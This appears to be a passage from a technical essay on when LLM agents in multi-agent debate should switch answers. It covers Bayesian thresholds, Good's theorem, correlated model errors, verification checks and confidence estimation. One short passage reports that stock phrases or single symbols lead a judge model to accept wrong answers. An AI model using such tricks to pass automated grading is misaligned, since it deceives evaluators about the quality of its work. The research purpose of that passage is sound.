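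Propositions 1 and 3 are correct if both c and q are above 0.5. Agents and challengers on two-option questions will usually meet this condition, so the sign of b is a reliable test of whether the agent ends up more confident. The size of b is a poor guide to which peers an agent should hear, because Proposition 2 can fail even under this condition. A program that ranked links by the exact b would rank a coin flip (b = 0) above a challenger that is right 90% of the time (b = −0.108). CONCAT instead ranks links with a simplified score, which behaves differently.

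When c is below 0.5, the threshold is lower than c, and b is positive for every challenger, because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Ma and colleagues take the lower threshold to mean that an uncertain agent can benefit even from a moderately confident dissenter, but the gain comes from the agent's poor starting choice. Suppose an agent is 40% sure of A and the challenger picks an answer by coin flip. The formula gives b = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a gain of 20 points. With only two possible answers, the agent is 60% sure of B, so it should have chosen B without asking anyone.

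### The value of listening

Measuring the value of a message requires comparing how well the agent would do with and without it on the same questions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a standard definition of a signal's value, which is the expected performance of an ideal Bayesian agent that receives the signal minus that agent's expected performance without it. A summary of Tomasik's *Expected value of information* (2007) warns that the colloquial version, the change in expected value from before to after learning something, can be misleading. The benefit b is that colloquial version applied to a disagreement.

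Suppose a program knows that the agents disagree and is deciding whether to tell the focal agent. If the agent never hears of the disagreement, it keeps A and is right with probability c(1 − q)/Z. If it hears and switches, it is right with probability (1 − c)q/Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

value once the disagreement is known = (q − c)/Z

when q exceeds c, and zero otherwise. For c = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the value is 0.1/0.26, or 0.385. This is the rise from 31% to 69%.

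Before anyone has compared the answers, the program must also allow for the chance that they agree. If c and q are both at least 0.5, agreement gives the agent no reason to change its answer, so the message is useful only in a disagreement, which has probability Z. Multiplying by Z gives

value beforehand = max(0, q − c).

The 80% agent gains ten percentage points from a 90% challenger.

The benefit b is one part of this calculation. The two agents agree on 74% of questions, and agreement raises the agent's confidence from 80% to 97.3%, a change of +0.173. They disagree on the other 26%, where the change is −0.108. The average change is 0.74 × 0.173 − 0.26 × 0.108 = 0.10, which equals the value of listening. The CONCAT formula leaves out the agreements, so the drop in confidence after a disagreement counts as a reason to avoid a useful source.

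The same distinction applies when researchers measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) separates the gain an agent expects from a search from the gain it realizes. The paper notes that language-model agents are not perfect Bayesian updaters and that misleading material can make the realized gain negative. But even a perfect updater sometimes realizes a negative gain. The 80% agent's uncertainty (entropy) rises by 0.17 bits when the 90% challenger dissents, although it falls by 0.36 bits when averaged over agreement and dissent.

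If q is lower than c, listening to the peer changes the agent's confidence but not its answer, so it doesn't improve accuracy. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) reports a parallel result for a model choosing how to word a message to another model. Asking the recipient a question can reveal a great deal about it and still be useless if the answer doesn't change which message is best.

A challenger that is usually wrong on two-option questions can be valuable if the agent knows this. If the challenger is right only 10% of the time, an agent that is right 80% of the time on its own could be right 90% of the time by always choosing the opposite of the challenger's answer. With such cases included, the challenger's value before it answers is the largest of 0, q − c and 1 − q − c for any c of at least 0.5.

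Real agents don't always switch when they should. Suppose an agent switches in a fixed share, s, of its disagreements and is no more likely to switch when the challenger is right. Its accuracy then changes by s × (q − c). An 80% agent that switches in 30% of disagreements gains three points from a 90% challenger, while an 80% agent that always switches loses 20 points to a 60% challenger. For any s above zero, the change from harm to benefit still comes at q = c.

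### Good's theorem

Listening never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that uses what it hears correctly. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for evidence in general in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). As Torsell explains, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why people should prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. Good showed that a rational agent that can make a free observation before choosing expects to do at least as well as it would by choosing without looking.

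In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reduces the proof to the order of two operations. An agent without the evidence adds up each option's prospects over everything that might happen, then picks the option with the highest total. An agent with the evidence picks the best option for each thing that might happen, then adds up the results. The calculation for the 80% agent and the 90% challenger follows.

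| Challenger's answer | Probability that A is correct | Probability that B is correct | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Without listening, the agent has to choose one column for both rows, and its best choice is A, which scores 0.80. If it listens, it can choose separately in each row and reach 0.90. Being able to choose separately can't lower its expected score, because it can still choose A in both rows. Listening adds nothing if the same option is best in every row, as happens here when q is below c.

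Several people discovered the result independently. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript from the 1920s and that L. J. Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell finds a closely related argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper. Graves extended the result to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989). For instance, an agent might read a rambling reply and be only 70% sure which answer the challenger meant.

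Ma and colleagues derive b for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the more probable answer. By Good's theorem, a free message can't lower that agent's expected accuracy, which is a serious problem for their interpretation of a negative b. The debate experiments show that messages do harm real language models, but the harm must come from differences between those models and the agent in the derivation, so the exact b can't predict it.

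The theorem is about averages. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with someone who can hear a free tip before betting on a horse. Listening is rational even though the tip may mislead. Similarly, the 80% agent gains on average by switching whenever the 90% challenger dissents, although some switches give up a correct answer.

The theorem also depends on how the agent handles evidence and on whether observing changes the situation. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected utility when actions alter the probabilities of the states they depend on. Skyrms points out that making the observation must not spoil what the agent is choosing about, and recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to update correctly and then choose the best option. Ahmed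 and Salow mention forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value among the failings that can make the theorem fail. A language-model agent could easily take a signal at face value. If an agent that is right 80% of the time believes a challenger's stated confidence of 95%, but the challenger is right only 60% of the time, the agent will switch at every disagreement and its accuracy will fall to 60%.

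*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tests separately whether a message preserves the information needed for a decision, whether the sender selects the relevant evidence, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. The guarantee in Good's theorem does not apply to a recipient that uses the evidence incorrectly.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that looking at evidence can be a mistake even for an agent that processes it perfectly. In their example, a hand points to one of 60 positions on an unmarked clock, and a glance shows only that it is within one position of the truth. If the hand is at 53, the glance rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on an even number and loses. The observer also loses whenever the true number is even, because two of the three remaining positions are then odd. Their argument depends on the observer being unable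 to tell exactly what evidence the glance supplied, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute this description. An agent reading "A" or "B" from a challenger is in a simpler position, because it can tell which answer it has received.

### Adding the cost of a message

Reading a message uses tokens and time, which Good's theorem leaves out. *Value of Information* (2026) accounts for this in the usual way for agents that can ask a user questions. The agent weighs the expected improvement in its final action against the burden of asking. The same comparison works for a challenger's message. Let k be the value of the tokens and time needed to read it, as a fraction of the value of one correct answer. An agent that doesn't know whether the challenger agrees should read the message only when q − c exceeds k. If it knows that they disagree, it should read the message when (q − c)/Z exceeds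 k.

The two conditions can give different results. Suppose the challenger is 82% reliable, the agent is 80% confident, and reading a message is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.05 correct answers on average. Reading every message adds only 0.02, which is too little. But the answers differ with probability 0.308, so reading a message after a disagreement adds 0.02/0.308, or about 0.065, and the agent should read it. A program can save resources by comparing the final answers first, which takes very few tokens, and passing on messages only when the answers differ.

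Ma and colleagues designed CONCAT to save communication, and a strong enough need to do so could in principle justify their threshold. At that threshold, the challenger's answer has probability c of being correct and the agent's has probability 1 − c, so switching gains 2c − 1 correct answers on average. The threshold is therefore the right place to cut links between disagreeing agents if avoiding one message is worth 2c − 1 correct answers. That is 0.6 of a correct answer for an agent that is 80% confident and 0.8 for one that is 90% confident. Few applications would value avoiding a message that highly, and there is no obvious reason for the value to rise with the agent's confidence.

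### What could justify the higher threshold

The CONCAT threshold correctly identifies when an agent can switch answers without losing confidence, which some systems require. Suppose an agent must consult a person unless it is at least 80% sure, and it is 80% sure of A when a challenger answers B. If the challenger is 95% reliable, B has an 83% chance of being correct, so the agent can act on it. If the challenger is 90% reliable, B has only a 69% chance, so the agent should consult someone, though it should still choose B if it has to answer without help. In general, the agent can act on B if the challenger's odds of being correct are at least the agent's original odds multiplied by the odds of the required confidence level. The CONCAT threshold is the case in which the required level equals the agent's original confidence.

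As a switching rule, the threshold would suit an agent for which a wrong switch is worse than a wrong refusal. If a wrong switch is λ times as bad, the agent should switch when odds(q) exceeds λ × odds(c). Setting λ equal to odds(c) gives the CONCAT threshold, so a wrong switch would have to be 1.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal for an agent that is 60% confident, 4 times as bad at 80%, 9 times at 90% and 99 times at 99%.

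Ordinary consequences don't follow this pattern. Deleting a needed file does the same damage whether the agent was 60% or 99% sure that the program needed it. A public reversal might lose more trust if the agent had sounded very confident, but so might defending a wrong answer, and λ depends on the ratio of the two losses. Ma and colleagues offer no such justification, and their utility function treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

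Wanting accurate confidence doesn't justify the threshold either. Suppose developers penalize each reported probability by its squared distance from 1 if the answer is correct, or from 0 if it is wrong. When the 80% agent and the 90% challenger disagree, an agent that keeps reporting 80% for A has an average penalty of 0.455, compared with 0.213 for one that switches and reports 69% for B.

People do seem to need stronger evidence to abandon their own view than to keep it. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments in which players could learn from one another's choices as well as from a private signal. The average player went against the private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. This corresponds to a λ of 2 and puts the threshold for an 80% confident agent at 0.889, still below CONCAT's 0.941. In an earlier version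 of the paper, Weizsäcker found that players earned on average only 53% of the possible payoffs in situations where they should have followed others. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on the paper, object that the test relies on estimates of quantities whose true values the experimenters had announced, and may therefore find irrationality where there is none. Even if the 2-to-1 pattern is real, it only describes what people do, and the lost earnings are a reason not to copy it.

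A more promising defense is that challengers overstate their confidence. Suppose a challenger's stated log-odds are always twice what its record warrants, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 94.1% confidence and 90% of the time when it reports 98.8%. If the agent's own confidence, c, is accurate, requiring the stated log-odds to exceed 2 × log-odds(c) is the same as requiring the challenger's true reliability to exceed c. But this defense works only if the challenger is overconfident and the agent isn't. If both are copies of one model and both overstate their log-odds by a factor of two, the agent should halve both log-odds, which means switching whenever the challenger's stated confidence is higher than its own.

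The threshold is also right when another agent has independently given the same answer as the focal agent. If both agents are 80% reliable and answer A, their combined log-odds in favor of A are 2.77, and a lone challenger must be more than 94.1% reliable to outweigh them. In CONCAT, each leader represents a group of agents with the same answer, so a leader may well have such support. The challenger may have support too, but the formula does not include the number of agents in either group.

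## Adapting the rule to several options, several challengers and shared errors

Comparing q with c works when a question has two possible answers, the agent faces one challenger, and the two make mistakes independently. For other disagreements, the agent can go back to Bayes' rule and work out the odds of the challenger's answer, B, against its own answer, A:

odds of B against A = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(challenger says B if B is correct) / P(challenger says B if A is correct)].

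P(A) and P(B) are the agent's probabilities for the two answers before it heard the challenger. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio of what the challenger said. The agent should switch to B if the result is above 1 and no third answer has become more likely than B. On a two-option question, P(A) is c, P(B) is 1 − c and the likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q), which gives the earlier rule.

### Several options

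Suppose a question has K options, and a mistaken agent is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong ones. The challenger says B with probability q if B is correct and (1 − q)/(K − 1) if A is correct, so the likelihood ratio is (K − 1)q/(1 − q). For a 90% reliable challenger, this is 9 with two options and 27 with four. The same answer is stronger evidence when there are more options because a mistaken challenger is less likely to pick B.

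But the agent's own doubt also spreads over more options. It gives B a probability of only (1 − c)/(K − 1), and the two factors of K − 1 cancel:

odds of B against A = (1 − c)q / [c(1 − q)].

The odds are the same as before, so the agent should still switch exactly when q exceeds c. The probabilities differ slightly because both agents may now be wrong. When a 90% reliable challenger disagrees with an 80% confident agent on a four-option question, the challenger's answer has a 66% chance of being correct, the agent's has 29%, and the other two options share the remaining 5%.

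It is sometimes safe to assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) study programs that combine several models' answers without reading the questions. They shuffle the option labels at random, so a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong label. But an agent that reads the options may see that one wrong answer is far more tempting than the others, in which case the assumption is not safe.

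Suppose that when A is correct and the 90% challenger gets it wrong, it always says B. The likelihood ratio is then 9 instead of 27. If the agent is 80% sure of A and has spread the other 20% evenly over three options, the odds of B over A are 0.067/0.8 × 9, or 0.75. The agent should keep A, even though q exceeds c. If it had given B the whole 20% as the only serious alternative, the odds would be 2.25 and it should switch.

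### Runner-up answers

An agent's confidence in its first choice doesn't determine the probability it gave the challenger's answer. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.35, leaving 0.05 for C and D together. A challenger that is right 55% of the time says B. If the challenger's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.15, or 3.67, and the odds of B against A are 0.35/0.60 × 3.67, or 2.14. The agent should switch and be 66% sure of B, although the challenger's accuracy q is lower than the agent's initial confidence c.

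If the agent had given B only 0.02, the same message would raise the odds of B against A to just 0.12. The agent should keep A, with its confidence falling only from 60% to 57%. It should keep A even if the challenger were right 70% of the time, more often than the agent expects to be right itself.

The table shows how reliable the challenger must be in each case. The agent is 60% sure of A throughout.

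| Probability of B | Probability of C and D together | Reliability needed to switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.364 |
| 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.600 |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.909 |

The threshold equals c only in the middle row, where the agent's doubt is evenly spread. An agent that records just its answer and its confidence can't tell which row it is in.

### Counting challengers

When several challengers independently name B, each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. If n challengers are equally reliable and all errors are evenly spread, the agent should switch when

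[(K − 1)q / (1 − q)]ⁿ > (K − 1)c / (1 − c).

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in its answer, and several independent challengers, each right 60% of the time, all give the same different answer. With two options, each challenger multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, and the product must exceed 9 for the agent to switch. Five challengers give 7.6 and six give 11.4, so the agent should switch only if there are at least six. With four options, each challenger multiplies the odds by 4.5, and the product must exceed 27. Two challengers give 20.25 and three give 91, so three are enough. Agreement is stronger evidence with four options because two challengers who are independently wrong would choose the same wrong answer only a third of the time.

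| Agent's confidence | q = 0.6, two options | q = 0.6, four options | q = 0.7, two options | q = 0.7, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c = 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| c = 0.95 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| c = 0.99 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Ai and colleagues derive the same rule in the form of a weighted vote. They give each model a weight equal to the logarithm of (K − 1)q/(1 − q), which extends Shapley and Grofman's log-odds weights to more than two options, and prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate if the models err independently. On a four-option question, the 90% agent has a weight of 3.30 and each 60% challenger has 1.50, so it takes three challengers to outweigh the agent, though two come close. They also show that the weighted vote is more accurate than the best member of a group whenever the other members' weights add up to more than that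 member's.

Challengers who disagree with one another give an agent much less reason to switch than challengers who agree. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of A on a four-option question, and two challengers, each right 70% of the time, dissent. If both say B, B is about four times as likely as A. If one says B and the other says C, A has a 44% chance of being right, and B and C have 26% each. The agent should then keep A, even though A is more likely to be wrong than right.

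On open-ended questions, the formula gives even weak challengers a lot of weight. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If two challengers that are each right only 30% of the time name the same number, the formula would have a 90% confident agent switch to their answer, because two independent mistakes would almost never match. But a common mistake, such as forgetting one case in a count, can lead many solvers to the same wrong number.

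### Shared errors in a single disagreement

If the agent faces only one challenger, shared errors don't change which answer it should choose. Let r be the probability that both agents are right about a question. The challenger alone is right with probability q − r, and the agent alone is right with probability c − r. When they disagree, the odds of B against A are therefore

(q − r) / (c − r).

These odds are above 1 exactly when q exceeds c, whatever r is. The result holds for average accuracies over a set of questions, so c and q must be accuracies on the kind of question in dispute. For example, a challenger with a better overall record may do worse on chemistry.

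Shared errors do change the strength of the evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim. The same identity gives the probability that any two agents are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For an agent that is right 80% of the time and a challenger that is right 90% of the time, independent errors would coincide on 2% of questions. At a correlation of 0.39, the average in a panel of language models described below, they coincide on 6.7%. On two-option questions, the agents then disagree less often, on 17% of questions instead of 26%, and the challenger is right in 80% of those disagreements instead of 69%.

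This happens because the two agents tend to fail together on hard questions. They disagree less often when the challenger is wrong, so the challenger is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. The effect reverses for a weaker challenger. If it is right only 70% of the time, the same correlation lowers its chance of being right in a disagreement from 37% to 29%.

The CONCAT threshold changes with the correlation, but the switching threshold stays at c. At a correlation of 0.39, the 90% reliable challenger just reaches the CONCAT threshold for the 80% confident agent, yet switching at every disagreement still raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

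### Shared errors among several challengers

With several challengers, shared errors can reverse the decision. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of A on a two-option question, and three challengers that are each right 70% of the time say B. If they err independently, their answers multiply the odds of B by 12.7, more than the factor of 9 needed to make B as likely as A, so the agent should switch to B with 59% confidence. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no evidence. The odds of B then rise by a factor of only 2.33, and the agent should keep A with 79% confidence.

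Even a small chance of copying can change the agent's decision. Suppose the three challengers usually work independently but sometimes all repeat an answer from one source that is right 70% of the time. If this happens on more than about 5% of questions, the agent should keep A. Independent challengers rarely all give the same wrong answer, so occasional copying accounts for much of the risk that all three agree on a wrong answer.

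Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) describes mathematically how a model might make this mistake. In their account, a model's next response depends on what it would have written alone, multiplied by a separate factor for each peer response it reads, so a response that appears three times contributes three factors. As similar responses accumulate, they eventually outweigh the other responses and the question itself.

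CONCAT avoids this by using one leader per answer. Ma and colleagues built each of their test systems on a single language model. When agents are copies of one model, counting a group as one challenger may well be more accurate than counting every member. The same method would discard most of the evidence if the agents were independent.

Measuring how often each pair of challengers errs together isn't enough to decide whether to switch. If any two of the three 70% challengers are both wrong on exactly 9% of questions, as independence would predict, all three could still be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 9% of questions. Full independence would make it 2.7%, but if it is more than 3.7%, the 90% confident agent should keep A. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, correlations between pairs can't determine how often a group of three or more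 fails together.

Sometimes one more dissenter should make the agent less inclined to switch. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider witnesses who pick the same suspect from a police line-up. A badly run line-up can lead almost every witness to the same person, guilty or not, so the more witnesses agree, the more likely it is that the line-up was faulty. In their model, if only one line-up in 10,000 has this fault, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

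The same can happen to agents that read the same faulty document. Suppose a fault in the document leads every challenger to say B on 1% of two-option questions, whichever answer is correct. The challengers are otherwise independent and right 70% of the time. The fault doesn't affect the focal agent, which is 90% sure of A and so should switch only if the likelihood ratio is above 9.

| Challengers who all say B | Likelihood ratio without the fault | With the fault on 1% of questions | Should the agent switch in the second case? |
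|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 12.7 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 69 | 14.2 | Yes |
| 6 | 161 | 11.8 | Yes |
| 7 | 377 | 8.96 | No |
| 10 | 4,784 | 3.8 | No |

Seven independent challengers who are each right 70% of the time would all be right on only 8% of questions. When all seven agree, the agent has to seriously consider that they may agree for some reason other than the answer being correct.

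### How often language models share errors

Repeated answers from one model are poor substitutes for independent votes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs that sampled models 50 times on each question. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the results. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time. Answers with more agreement still tended to be right more often, but counting 40 matching samples as independent votes would make the agent almost certain of an answer that had only about an even chance of being right.

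Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option MMLU questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, such pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

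This undermines the assumption of evenly spread errors and can change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of A on a four-option question, and two challengers that are each right 60% of the time say B. The agent should switch if the pair's likelihood ratio for B over A is above 12. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, the ratio is 20.25, so the agent should switch. If mistaken challengers choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 11.25, and the agent should keep A. The ratio would be lower still if one challenger's mistake also made the other more likely to be mistaken.

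Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a whole panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of models. For nine models the result is 2.18, and at this correlation no number of models could exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people themselves disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

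The effective number is a rough guide, since the formula describes the precision of an average rather than the strength of a unanimous verdict. The 90.9% is more useful, because an agent that faces a unanimous panel can treat it as one challenger and set q to how often the panel is right when it is unanimous. On questions like Kohli's, an agent that is 95% sure should keep its answer even when all nine models agree on a different one, provided that its errors are independent of theirs. If it multiplied nine separate likelihood ratios instead, it would switch.

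Larger groups of models can all fail together more often than pairwise correlations predict. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but a similar excess appeared in a test of computer code.

Choosing a challenger from another model family gives limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. Gorbett and colleagues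 conclude that the models' accuracy matters more than their family.

Even so, models make enough different mistakes to learn from one another. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to find errors in other models' responses. A judge that always chose the right verdict when either model gave it would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. An agent has no such judge, but it can look at the reasons each side gives.

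### The challenger's argument as further evidence

The calculations so far use only the challenger's answer. To include its argument, let s be the probability that the argument passes a check if the challenger's answer is correct, and f the probability that it passes if the answer is wrong. When the argument passes, the agent multiplies the odds of B by s/f, so it should switch if

s/f > odds(c) / odds(q).

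Suppose an agent is 95% sure of A, and a challenger that is right 70% of the time says B. The agent's odds are 19 to 1 and the challenger's are 2.33 to 1, so the ratio s/f must exceed 8.1. A check that passes 90% of correct arguments and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 9, which is just enough. If the challenger's argument passes, the agent should switch to B with 53% confidence. If it fails, the agent multiplies the odds of B by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 1/9 here, and should be about 99% sure of A.

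Many language-model checks are much weaker than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated grading, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. It also cites a specialized grader, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table applies both graders' error rates to the case where the agent is 95% sure and the challenger is right 70% of the time.

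| Check | s | f | Ratio if the argument passes | Chance that B is correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.838 | 0.336 | 2.5 | 23% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.020 | 30.4 | 79% |

Passing the stricter check is a much better reason to switch because fewer wrong arguments pass it, even though it rejects more than a third of correct solutions. But AceMath-7B-RM was tested on wrong solutions that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, and a challenger's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

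The rate f depends heavily on which model wrote the argument. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its ratio would be only 3.1 for the weaker model's solutions and 1.2 for the stronger model's. They also found that weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models tended to build a coherent argument on an early mistake. A strong challenger's argument may therefore add little evidence beyond its track record, although that record will usually be better than a weak challenger's.

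Text that contains no argument can also fool agents. According to *Checking the Checkers*, single symbols or stock phrases for opening a line of reasoning led one judge model, Llama-3-70B, to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. Even if a check with that rate accepted every correct answer, its ratio would be only 1.24, so passing it is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

### When a check repeats the agent's own error

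A check adds evidence only if its result depends on something the agent hasn't already counted. In Chen, Niu and colleagues' model of debate, a judge measures the strength of each message given everything it already knows, so a message that contains nothing new leaves the judge's odds unchanged.

The agent breaks this condition if it checks an argument by comparing the conclusion with its own answer. Suppose an agent that is right 95% of the time on two-option questions accepts only arguments that reach its own answer. If the challenger's errors are independent of the agent's, the check passes 95% of the challenger's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones, so it looks excellent across all questions. But when the two disagree, the check always rejects the challenger's argument, so the rejection is no evidence about which of them is right.

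An agent that overlooked this would count its own answer twice. After a 70% reliable challenger disagrees, the odds of A should be 8.1 to 1, which is 89%. Treating the automatic rejection as evidence would multiply those odds by another 19 and raise the probability to more than 99%. To avoid this, the agent should use values of s and f from disagreements like the current one rather than from all arguments.

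Zhou and colleagues noticed that models checking a solution tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When the models rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. If the focal agent checks B by repeating the reasoning that led it to A, it will probably repeat any mistake in that reasoning.

The opposite error is to accept a bad argument because it looks familiar. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models check their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Checking helped most when the solutions came from another family and least when models checked their own.

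A simplified model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes this loss by multiplying a checker's chance of catching an error by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's errors and the solver's. A checker that would catch 80% of errors at zero correlation catches 40% at a correlation of 0.5, so f rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The paper calls it plausible but not established that giving the check to a new instance that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning reduces the correlation.

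The best checks don't rely on anyone's earlier solution. An agent can run a program on test cases, substitute a proposed value into an equation, or look up a passage that the challenger quotes. Such a check can still repeat an error if, for example, the agent bases the tests on the same misreading of the task that produced A. Running the same check three times, or checking three copies of the same argument, gives the agent little more evidence than doing it once.

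Some subjects offer few independent checks. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, including Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. It helped less with questions of factual knowledge, because checking an answer took much the same knowledge as producing it. If two agents disagree about the date of a treaty and neither can look it up, the focal agent has little to check an argument against except its own memory, which c already includes.

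## Estimating the agent's confidence and the challenger's reliability

The calculations so far assume that c and q are known, but a developer has to estimate both, and errors in the estimates can reverse the decision. For example, an agent that reports 99% confidence but is right on only 80% of such answers will keep its answer when an 85% reliable challenger disagrees, even though it should switch.

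### Ways to measure an agent's confidence

The table lists four common sources for c.

| Measure | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How much probability the model gives its chosen option as it writes it | Access to token probabilities |
| Average token probability | How predictable the whole response was to the model | Access to token probabilities |
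| Stated confidence | The rating the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct | Text output and usually one more request |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated runs give the same answer | Text output and several full runs |

Researchers often judge these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how well the scores match the actual rate of correct answers. A model that gave 99% confidence to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but could still be very poorly calibrated.

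On multiple-choice questions, the answer-token probability is a fairly good measure of confidence for models that answer without extended reasoning. In four such models, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings. On short factual questions without options, *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.820 for a score taken from the first token of the answer, compared with at most 0.793 for agreement among samples, which needed ten more runs, and 0.700 for stated confidence.

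The answer token's probability is less informative in reasoning models. These models have usually settled on an option before writing it, so the probability tends to be close to 1 whether the option is right or wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting off the reasoning 95% of the way through and reading the probabilities there, but stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than those probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

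CONCAT measures confidence by the average token probability, which can be high even when the model is unsure of its answer. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.98 but gives the digit that decides the answer a probability of only 0.50. The average is still 0.975. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the average is a simplified measure and suggest that alternatives such as entropy might be more accurate.

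Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and the average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. A developer should therefore record token probabilities as the agent generates its answer, rather than feeding the answer back in later.

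Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement, and the plain average of the two in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the confidence ratings given with the majority answer.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
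| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

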